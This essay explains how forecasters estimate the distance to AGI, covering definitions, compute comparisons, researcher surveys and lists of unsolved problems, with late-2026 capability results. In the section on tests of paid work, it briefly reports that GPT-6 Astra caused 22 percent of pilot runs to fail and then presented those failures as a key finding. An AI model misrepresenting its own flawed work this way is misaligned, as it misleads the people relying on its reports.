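# How forecasters estimate the distance to AGI: comparing capabilities, computing power and evolutionary history

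## What "distance to AGI" means and the main ways to estimate it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Attempts to forecast its arrival go back at least to 1973, when Donald Michie published a poll of British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser, 2015), a review of the forecasting literature, reports that almost all of them thought human-level computing was more than twenty years away. Forecasters since then have surveyed researchers, scored AI systems on tests, compared computers with brains and looked for evidence in the evolution of intelligence. Some conclude that AGI already exists, while others don't expect it until the next century.

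To forecast when AGI will arrive, a forecaster has to choose what counts as AGI, how capable AI is now, how to measure the distance between the two, and how fast that distance is shrinking. People who choose differently get different dates from the same facts. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker NVIDIA, said it had arrived. Neither man gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and the field has no generally accepted test.

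### The target

Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularized the term AGI starting in 2002, to distinguish their goals from research on single-purpose programs. Goertzel had in mind systems with some self-understanding that could learn to solve problems unknown when they were created. Definitions have since shifted towards things an outsider could measure, according to *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news essay on the history of the word. OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people, and the company's contract with Microsoft reportedly set the threshold at $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) again focuses on cognition, defining AGI as AI that equals or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill.

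A system can have breadth without depth, or the reverse. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general, in that people could ask them almost anything. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google believes AGI arrived with those early models for that reason.

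Survey researchers mostly ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), HLMI exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, excluding tasks such as jury service that require a human. The machines need only be feasible, not deployed. Other definitions are less demanding. Müller and Bostrom's, which Muehlhauser adopts as a starting point, requires a system that matches or beats a typical person in most professions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, requires machines to do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines can meet this threshold collectively, so a chess engine, a chatbot and a warehouse robot could together count as HLMI by dividing up the tasks, though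 none of them would be an AGI.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, not by comparison with people. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that causes a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Systems that could do the work of most of the world's full-time jobs, at roughly the cost of human labor, would probably qualify. A system that only read the scientific literature, formed hypotheses and designed experiments might also qualify if it sped up science enough. Karnofsky expected anything that met the usual definitions of AGI or HLMI to be transformative, so transformative AI should arrive no later than they do and could arrive sooner.

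A small change in what forecasters are asked to predict can move a forecast by decades. In the fall of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers about HLMI and 774 about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 and a 50 percent chance of full automation by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and machines that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

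Grace and colleagues do not know why. The definition may not be the only cause. Respondents reached the full-automation question after a series of questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made them think about obstacles. Also, only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

Muehlhauser's remedy was to put numbers in the definition. An HLMI might be a machine that, with six months' training or less, matches the median paid worker in 95 percent of occupations, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter target: a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks,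 for no more than five times the cost of human labor, which is 1/2,000 of Muehlhauser's limit. The median expert on its panel gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the median forecast for the year was 2050.

### Counting computation

Several methods measure the distance to AGI in computation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) explains that the computation used to train an AI system is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A number of FLOP is a total, like the miles in a journey, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, is a rate, like miles per hour. Writers often use "FLOPs" for both.

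A contributor to the forum discussion *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as a typical estimate for the human brain. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10²³ FLOP. The first figure is a rate and the second is a total, so dividing the second by the first gives a time, 10⁸ seconds, and doesn't mean that GPT-3 had a hundred million times the brain's power. At that rate, a brain would need about three years to perform as many operations as GPT-3's training did.

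An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 5,000 times GPT-3's total, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more. Epoch also finds that the training computation of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. If AGI needed a training run 10,000 times as large as Grok 4's, it would be four orders of magnitude away, which would take a little under six years at that pace.

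Training a model and running it require separate amounts of computation. In training, a computer adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using an enormous body of text. Running the model uses the finished parameters and takes computation for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, AI Tower's *Inference vs Training Compute* gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for training, or six operations per parameter for each token of text, and 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token produced, or two operations per parameter. The model would have to produce about 4 trillion tokens before running it had used as much computation as training it. At 100 tokens a second, running it takes only 1.4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, well below the estimate for the brain. A comparison with the brain's rate therefore helps estimate the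 computation needed to run a human-level system, but doesn't show how much is needed to train one.

Training FLOP has also become a less reliable guide to ability. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart that had extra training in reasoning and more time to think before answering. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, with a small amount of additional computation. Estimates of how fast computing capacity is growing also depend on what one counts. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November 2026 finding that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of the chips grew 2.6-fold.

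### What each method takes as its unit

The simplest method is to ask researchers for a date. The answer gives the distance in years but leaves out whatever measure of progress the researcher used to reach it. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecasters gave enough detail for critics to tell where they disagreed with the forecast.

Other forecasters measure the distance in unsolved problems. They list what AI cannot yet do and usually guess how long each problem will take to solve. For example, someone might reason that HLMI must be at least 20 years off because it requires hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and nobody is close to either.

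Tests measure how capable current systems are, and the results can be expressed as percentages or in hours. *A Definition of AGI* scores systems from 0 to 100 percent against human cognitive abilities, and gives 27 percent to GPT-4 (2023) and 57 percent to GPT-5 (2025). The research organization METR measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert.

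Such scales can be hard to use at their upper end. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters concede that they cannot tell what time horizon would correspond to this level of ability, or whether any finite one would. They now give most weight to a different unit, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

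Hardware comparisons use FLOP/s, usually at a given price. The forecaster estimates the brain's rate in FLOP/s, then extends the trend in computer prices to the year when a machine with that rate becomes affordable. Training-compute methods use total FLOP instead. They start from an anchor, a known quantity that stands in for the unknown amount AGI needs. Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report takes its anchors from biology. Evolutionary arguments use the history of life as evidence of how hard intelligence is to find. They measure the amount of search by how long natural selection took, how many lineages evolved similar abilities independently, or how many operations it would take to rerun the process on a computer.

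### Extrapolating the thing itself, or something underneath it

Demographers can estimate when the world's population will reach 10 billion by extending the population curve, because they can count people and the count has grown steadily. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky says AI has no comparable measure, since experts would disagree about any scale of how impressive a system is. He uses the example of a pan of water to suggest finding an underlying quantity that does change regularly.

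Suppose the water has warmed from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit in eight minutes and isn't bubbling yet. Someone with a thermometer who knows that water boils at 212° can work out that it has covered 80 of the 142 degrees and, at the same rate, will boil in about six minutes. Someone who extrapolates only from the bubbles seen so far will predict that none are coming. Karnofsky also gives a real example: in January 2020, hospitals were not overflowing with COVID-19 patients, but cases were growing exponentially, and some people foresaw the emergency from that growth.

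Forecasters who extrapolate computation can measure its growth fairly well, but they don't know how much AGI would require. Estimates based on brains and evolution are attempts to supply that number. If AGI needs three orders of magnitude more training computation than a forecaster assumed, the forecast will be more than four years too early at fivefold growth a year, and further off if growth slows. More computation also may not be enough by itself. Most of the AI scientists Muehlhauser had spoken to by 2015 expected software, rather than hardware, to hold HLMI back.

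### Where AI stands in late 2026

On many tests the leading systems have reached or passed human level. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6 percent on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. ARC-AGI-3 places a system in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the goals and rules. Astra scored 62.7 percent on this test in the standard set-up, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize, which runs the test, cautions that even a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. OpenAI also disclosed that a stronger internal model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Outside experts had not yet settled whether the proof was correct. AGI Society notes that the combined abilities of several systems are not the abilities of any one of them,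 so an estimate of how far AI has come depends on which systems a forecaster counts.

Models score lower when they are tested on paid work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from their own organization and graded the results as they would an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. The criteria they met may have been the easier ones, and every piece would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it, so the score does not mean the models are 65 percent of the way to automation. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs were unable to return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under study. Fable 5.1 does usually get basic charts right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates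 that step. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard.

The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that AI agents complete to a standard a paying client would accept. The best agent completed 2.5 percent when the index first appeared, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

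The writer Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A forecaster who averages over abilities will place a jagged system close to AGI, but one who defines AGI as human-level ability at every task has to measure from the system's weakest ability. Muehlhauser observed in 2015 that by the time the weakest ability reaches human level, the machine will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others.

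## Surveys that ask researchers how far their field has come

Specialists in speech recognition or robotics can probably say how much their specialty has improved, even though they may have no idea when AGI will arrive. Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, built a forecasting method on that assumption. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking people with 20 years in a subfield what share of the distance to human-level ability the subfield has covered in that time. He then calculates how long the rest will take at the same speed. His own guess in 2012, for the parts of AI that use probability, was 5 to 10 percent. A few colleagues with similar experience roughly agreed, and he concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and maybe many centuries.

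### Why the assumed speed matters so much

At a constant speed, a subfield that covers 5 percent of the distance in 20 years needs 400 years to cover all of it, so 380 years remain.

If the speed instead doubles every decade, and did so during the past 20 years too, the second of those decades contributed twice as much as the first, so the 5 percent splits into about 1.7 and 3.3 points. The next four decades add about 6.7, 13.3, 26.7 and 53.3 points. The subfield is just past halfway 30 years from now and reaches human level after about 39.

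The same calculation for other answers gives these results:

| Share covered in the past 20 years | Years left at constant speed | Years left if speed doubles every decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 62 |
| 5% | 380 | 39 |
| 10% | 180 | 29 |
| 20% | 80 | 20 |

Forecasts based on answers of 1 percent and 20 percent are 1,900 years apart if progress continues at a constant speed, but 42 years apart if its speed doubles every decade. A forecaster who knew how fast progress was accelerating could therefore manage with very rough percentages, while more precise percentages would help little if the forecaster had the acceleration wrong.

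Hanson assumed constant speed because neither he nor the colleagues he first asked had noticed any acceleration. But whether progress looks steady depends on how it is measured, and Hanson left that choice to the experts. If a speech recognizer's error rate falls from 40 percent to 20 and then to 10 over two equal periods, progress slows by half when measured in percentage points but stays steady when measured in halvings.

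Constant progress may also depend on inputs that grow very quickly. If computing power doubles every two years, a subfield that covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years did so while computing power grew about a thousandfold. Covering the other 95 percent at the same rate would take 380 years and 190 more doublings, a factor of about 10⁵⁷, which no physical computer could supply. Either growth in computing power stops long before then and the subfield slows down, or human-level ability takes far less computing power than this and the last 95 percent goes much faster than the first 5. Someone who thinks progress in AI depends on new ideas, and that hardware makes little difference, can reject this argument.

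### What researchers answered

Between 2012 and 2017 Hanson put his question to about 15 experts, often at conferences or after talks. Melanie Mitchell estimated that research on analogical reasoning had come 5 percent of the way in 20 years. Claire Cardie said 20 percent for natural language processing, and Aaron Dollar said less than 1 percent for robotic grasping. Hanson asked the experts to judge each field as people saw it 20 years earlier, because anyone who draws the boundaries in hindsight can pick the areas that progressed well.

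The research group AI Impacts turned the answers into dates in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). The median expert's answer implies a wait of 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5 percent progress in 20 years, given in 2012, produces exactly this number. At that rate the whole task takes 400 years, and subtracting the 20 already spent and the eight between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372.

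Nine of the experts also described how the speed had changed. Four said progress had sped up, three said it had held steady and two said it had slowed. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers by year, and all four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later. Three of those four told Hanson that progress had sped up only in the last two to five years. If they were right, a 20-year average underestimates the speed at the time of the survey, because most of those years were slower.

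The 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI asked machine-learning researchers a similar question. Respondents named the area they had worked in longest, how many years they had spent there, and what fraction of the distance to human level the area had covered since they started. AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out the four in which respondents put their area at or beyond human level already. The median implied wait was 36 years from 2020, about a tenth of the figure from Hanson's survey.

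Part of the difference comes from experience. Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the median implied wait was 142 years for the eight such people, 86 years for the 38 people with at least ten years of experience, and 24 years for the 69 with less than ten.

AI Impacts offers two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, in which case newcomers had seen only the faster period. Or less experienced researchers may overestimate the significance of progress. The first explanation has some support, since 67 percent of respondents said progress in their area was faster in the second half of their time working in it.

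Acceleration would have to be quite sharp to explain the whole gap, though. A report of 12 percent progress in 20 years implies a wait close to the veterans' 142 years. If the speed of progress had doubled every decade, a colleague who joined five years ago should report about 5 percent, which implies a wait of around 90 years. The newcomers' answers implied 24 years, so a doubling every decade accounts for less than half the difference. Either progress had sped up more than that or the newcomers overestimated the progress they had seen. Some of the gap may also be due to chance, since there were only eight veterans.

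### How many subfields AGI needs

Both calculations use the date for the median subfield, so they assume that human-level AI arrives when half of the subfields have reached human level. Hanson's results would be very different under another rule. Boi Faltings told him that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in timetabling) had passed human level 20 years earlier. Thore Husfeldt thought that explanation in terms humans can understand had covered less than 0.5 percent of the distance, which leaves more than 3,980 years at constant speed. The slowest subfield determines the date if AGI needs all of them, but AGI could arrive centuries before the median subfield reaches human level if it needs only a few.

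AI Impacts acknowledges that a few subfields might be enough, and that some subfields AGI needs may not exist yet. Grace and colleagues also point out that some subfields are abilities, such as speech recognition, while others are methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. AGI needs the abilities but not every method. If one method works well enough to automate everything, the subfields that study other methods may still be far from human level when AGI arrives.

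Language models began as research on predicting text, but they now write software and solve hard mathematics problems, which used to be work for other subfields. A survey of separate specialists is likely to miss this kind of progress because each one extrapolates from the methods their own field uses.

The 2016 answers are also inconsistent. Answers from people who named machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied 32 years, while answers from people who named a narrower subfield implied 44. The broad field ought to have the later date, because if machine learning as a whole reaches human level, its parts should have reached it too.

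When Grace and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2023, the median implied wait was 19 years. They treat this only as a rough check on other forecasts, because human-level AI doesn't correspond to any particular share of subfields reaching human level. But they argue that it would be odd if most researchers' fields were on course to reach human level at a very different time from AI in general.

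### Asking for a date

Most large surveys ask for a date directly. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that the median respondent to a 2012–2013 survey gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI around 2040 to 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2075. That survey used the looser definition of HLMI described earlier. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues 2017) used the stricter one, which covers every task, as did the repeat surveys by Grace and others in 2022 and 2023.

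Each respondent to these three surveys gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey teams fitted a curve to each person's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who responded | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| 10 percent chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50 percent chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
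| 50 percent chance of full automation of labor | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Only some respondents answered each question. In 2016, for example, 259 people answered the question about HLMI and 97 answered the one about full automation. The 2022 date for HLMI is sometimes given as 2059, the result AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reported before small changes to the analysis.

From 2016 to 2022 the predicted date for HLMI hardly moved, so the expected wait shortened by about a year each year. The date then moved 13 years earlier within fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in who responded doesn't explain the shift. Grace and colleagues invited authors from four more publication venues in 2023, but the new group's date was within a few months of the original group's.

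Expectations about particular tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, the expected date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks it moved later. Between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved later for 15 of 18 tasks, even though the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. If respondents had based their HLMI date on the tasks it requires, they would probably have moved both in the same direction. However, HLMI depends on the hardest tasks, which may not be among the 32.

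According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one in early 2026. Smaller panels have reported since. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting other events) about the commercial AGI system described earlier. Assuming such a system arrives before 2100, the experts' median date was 2050, and they gave it a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

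Panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which could be earlier or later than its actual arrival. In 2025, critics objected that a report from the institute had presented panelists' guesses about one another's views, given in answer to a similar question, as a plain probability. The institute then reworded the report, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel.

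Who is surveyed matters too. Half the participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them, roughly, as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Their target was also somewhat easier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives the definition as AI better than humans at every cognitive task, which leaves out physical work. It is hard to tell how much of the 20-year difference from the 2026 expert panel comes from the definition and how much from the people.

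### Answers that contradict each other

In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability, such as 50 percent. They asked the other half how probable HLMI was within a given number of years. Answers to the first question implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years, and answers to the second implied 34, although a person with a settled opinion would answer both consistently. That difference is larger than the shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wording doesn't explain the shift, because both surveys used both versions, and even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022.

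The long delay between HLMI and full automation of labor appeared in every round, at 77 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and 69 in 2023. The Grace and colleagues preprint suggests further reasons for it. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they considered occupations but not when they considered tasks. They may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to consider only what was feasible. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes that mistake when it describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

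Those explanations don't account well for the 2016 answers about the job of AI researcher. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do AI research, so that job should be automatable by the time HLMI arrives. Grace and colleagues report the answers by where respondents studied as undergraduates. Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109. They also expected machines to be able to do all occupations in 104 years, five years before they could do AI research. North Americans expected HLMI in 74 years and the automation of AI research in 124.

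The 2023 results contain a similar puzzle. The combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. The first figure averages all respondents' probability curves and the second is a median, so a minority with very early dates could explain part of the difference.

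Experience also had inconsistent effects. Veterans' percentages in the 2016 survey implied a much longer wait than newcomers' did, so veterans should have given later dates for HLMI, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority did not predict the dates people gave. The median wait implied by the percentages and the median answer to the direct question were both 36 years from 2020, but the two methods no longer agree when respondents are separated by experience.

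All this suggests that most respondents, however much they knew about machine learning, had no forecast in mind before they opened the survey and improvised one from whatever the question made them think of. Only 7.6 percent of those asked in 2023 said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI would arrive, and a typical respondent finished the whole survey in about 16 minutes.

### What averaging can and cannot repair

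Averaging forecasts helps when people make different mistakes. If one respondent's date is 20 years too late and another's is 20 years too early, the average is right. Averaging doesn't help when everyone errs in the same direction, for instance because they have all just seen the same impressive product or answered a question that led them to think about obstacles.

A larger sample doesn't solve this problem. With 1,714 answers, Grace and colleagues could measure the average opinion of AI researchers quite precisely, and their margin of error was narrower than in 2022, though they point out that individual forecasts had not converged. The margin of error doesn't measure how accurate that average opinion is.

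Combining the two versions of the question gives 24 years, a compromise between 17 and 34. This estimate has a similar limit, because nobody knows which version leads to better forecasts, and the true number of years could fall outside that range.

Surveys are more useful for tracking changes in opinion, as long as the question and the kind of people asked stay the same. Any bias from the wording should then affect each round in roughly the same way. Comparisons are risky when the wording changes. *Forecasting AI Progress* includes answers from people who also took part in the 2016 survey. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, although the 2019 definition was less demanding. Their views may have changed, or the new questions may have prompted different answers. AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data is not directly comparable for this reason.

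### Whether experts predict better than other people

A well-known 2012 study provides no evidence on whether experts forecast AI better than lay people, because the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared AI predictions going back decades and reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's. AI Impacts later found that they had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, thinking it showed whether the person was an expert.

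Grace and colleagues make a case for listening to researchers anyway. Although nobody can predict individual breakthroughs, long-run progress has been remarkably regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, and on some AI tasks. Researchers who know those trends could use them to make forecasts. But Grace and colleagues also cite a long study of political forecasting in which experts did worse than simple statistical extrapolation. Few AI researchers have had any practice at forecasting AI progress, despite their expertise in building AI.

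The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel the narrower question of when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80 percent success rate. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their skill at forecasting in general, expected faster progress than the experts did, with a median of 2028.

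In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts for the previous 18 months with actual results. AI experts were more accurate than superforecasters and the public, but they too underestimated progress. Their advantage over such a short period may not carry over to forecasts of AGI, which many of the same experts place decades away.

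## Judging the distance from what AI still cannot do

Some forecasters estimate the distance to AGI from the problems AI has yet to solve, which doesn't require a survey or a test score. They list these problems and imagine the shortest path to a system that can solve them all. Muehlhauser called this method "path-specific forecasting". It gives a lower bound, a date before which HLMI is unlikely to arrive, though it could arrive much later.

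Muehlhauser's sample list of gaps included long-term memory, hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals, and then into still smaller ones), and combining logical reasoning with statistical machine learning. He also gave an example from video games. In 2015 the most general AI system couldn't beat every game for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Someone who thought games measured progress well might guess that AI would need at least 15 more years to match people at every PlayStation 3 game, and might ignore the subject until a program beat *Grand Theft Auto V* using only the pixels on the screen. Muehlhauser had not seen anyone base such estimates on much more than gut feeling. He said the same kind of reasoning was partly why he confidently predicted no HLMI within 10 years.

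He was right, since no system had met his definition of HLMI by October 2025. But the gaps on his list closed unevenly. Language models learned to reason through problems step by step without a separate logic program. They also plan well enough to finish many software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. Chatbots have some long-term memory, but they still don't get better at a job over several months as a new employee would.

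DeepMind's program MuZero later learned 57 Atari games, but newer games took longer. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expected in November 2026 that AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store for PC games, by 2027. If Erdil is right, the guess of at least 15 years was slightly too long. By then, however, an OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and a forecaster who was waiting for AI to learn *Grand Theft Auto V* would have had no warning of that.

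### What the argument assumes

To get from a list of gaps to a date for AGI, a forecaster needs three premises:

1. The list of missing abilities is complete.
2. Each missing ability needs its own breakthrough.
3. Forecasters can judge in advance how hard each breakthrough will be.

If all three are true, the forecaster can estimate how long each gap will take to close and add the times, or use the longest if researchers can work on all the gaps at once.

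Steve Newman, a programmer who writes about AI, made a forecast like this in early 2025 in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95 percent of economic activity. He thought models still needed to be able to keep learning after training, keep and revise notes as they worked, and handle messy problems with no clear right answer. He counted one major breakthrough, training models to reason, in the roughly two years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3. Because he thought AGI needed several more, he expected it to take at least twice that long. He had a hard time imagining AGI before the end of 2028 unless breakthroughs came unusually fast.

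Newman didn't think his list was complete. In August 2025, in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, he wrote that he didn't know what AI was missing, only that something was. He compared AI to the film clips he used to watch at an annual computer graphics conference. Each year's clips looked realistic until the next year's showed hair moving more naturally, which made the earlier hair look like a cartoon. He also noticed that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had just named continuous learning as the gap between current systems and AGI, which Newman had never heard him do. If some gaps become visible only after others close, any AGI date based on today's list will be too early.

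A lower bound can still be valid if the list is incomplete, because anything the forecaster left out would only make AGI arrive later. But the bound is valid only if AGI needs everything on the list, and it may not. Newman points out that an AI's speed, breadth of knowledge and ability to make a thousand attempts at a problem could make up for a remaining weakness.

A single breakthrough can also close several gaps. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation, but it also proved good at predicting text of all kinds and generating images. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that reasoning models began with high-school mathematics and simple programming, then became useful in many other fields. At Newman's rate of one breakthrough every two years, closing three gaps one at a time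 would take six years, but closing all three with one discovery would take only two.

However, AI companies teach many skills one at a time. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel describes hundreds of experts producing examples for each skill, even one as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. So a general method may still need separate data for each skill that AI lacks.

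Forecasters have a poor record of judging in advance how hard a problem will be for AI. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until about 2012, when object recognition suddenly improved. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s. They had not yet thought of running them on graphics processors. A forecaster who assumed that vision needed a new theory would have overestimated how far away it was.

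Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and underestimate how hard a problem is. Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel counted two years between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, even though training a model on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers sounds simple. He took this as a sign that people were underestimating harder problems, such as getting AI to operate a computer reliably.

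### Why AI's achievements don't form a scale

A forecaster could ask how quickly AI's achievements are becoming more impressive instead of counting gaps. Karnofsky writes that this would be convenient if AI passed a fourth-grade science exam, then a fifth-grade exam, then earned a PhD and finally did Nobel-level research, at regular intervals over decades. It would also be convenient if AI took over truck driving first, then teaching, then medicine and then science.

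AI doesn't gain abilities in the order people do. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, long before any program could reliably tell photographs of dogs from photographs of cats, a task that was still the subject of a public competition in 2013. AI might also follow the order of animal brains, first matching the hardest things an insect can do, then those a mouse can do, then those a monkey can do. In that case, someone waiting for AI to reach the level of a fourth-grader might see no sign of progress until just before AGI.

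Even a child's progress would be hard to extrapolate if we didn't already know how people grow up. Someone who watched a child from birth to age eight couldn't tell that the child was about a third of the way to being able to start a business or make a scientific discovery.

AI's progress in mathematics has since come close to the orderly progression Karnofsky thought we couldn't count on. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could barely solve any high-school competition problems in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in 2026 one solved Navier–Stokes in 88 hours. A person would learn these skills in roughly the same order, but AI took three years instead of several decades, so forecasters had little time to notice the trend and use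 it.

Progress in mathematics is also a poor guide to progress in other abilities. Erdil expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027, well after AI began solving problems that had defeated professional mathematicians. AI might rank below a ten-year-old on a scale based on housework, even though it would rank above most professors on one based on mathematics.

Karnofsky doubts that experts could agree on any such scale, partly because he has often heard one AI researcher call a new result huge while another dismissed it as minor. He also quotes Cotra's Bio Anchors report, which describes two opposite readings of the same systems. Researchers who expected transformative AI within a decade or two said that AI could essentially see as well as people, understand written information and win at almost any strategy game. They thought the remaining progress would come from larger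 models trained on a broader range of problems. Researchers who expected a longer wait said that AI needed far more data than people, couldn't apply what it learned in slightly different situations and showed little logical or causal reasoning. They thought transformative AI would take several major breakthroughs. Open Philanthropy had at least one technical adviser on each side.

Both groups could accept all of these facts and still predict different dates, because they disagreed about which facts were important. Later events haven't settled the argument. Models now reason well enough to solve open mathematical problems, which supports the optimists, but they still need far more data than people do.

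### Errors in both directions

How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a workshop report, includes the assumption that the two match in a list of fallacies from a talk by Melanie Mitchell. In 1988, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could play checkers or take intelligence tests like an adult but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel easy because evolution spent a very long time perfecting them, while abstract thought is too recent for people to be good at it. Anyone who overlooks this may conclude that AGI is close because a computer can beat the best human chess players.

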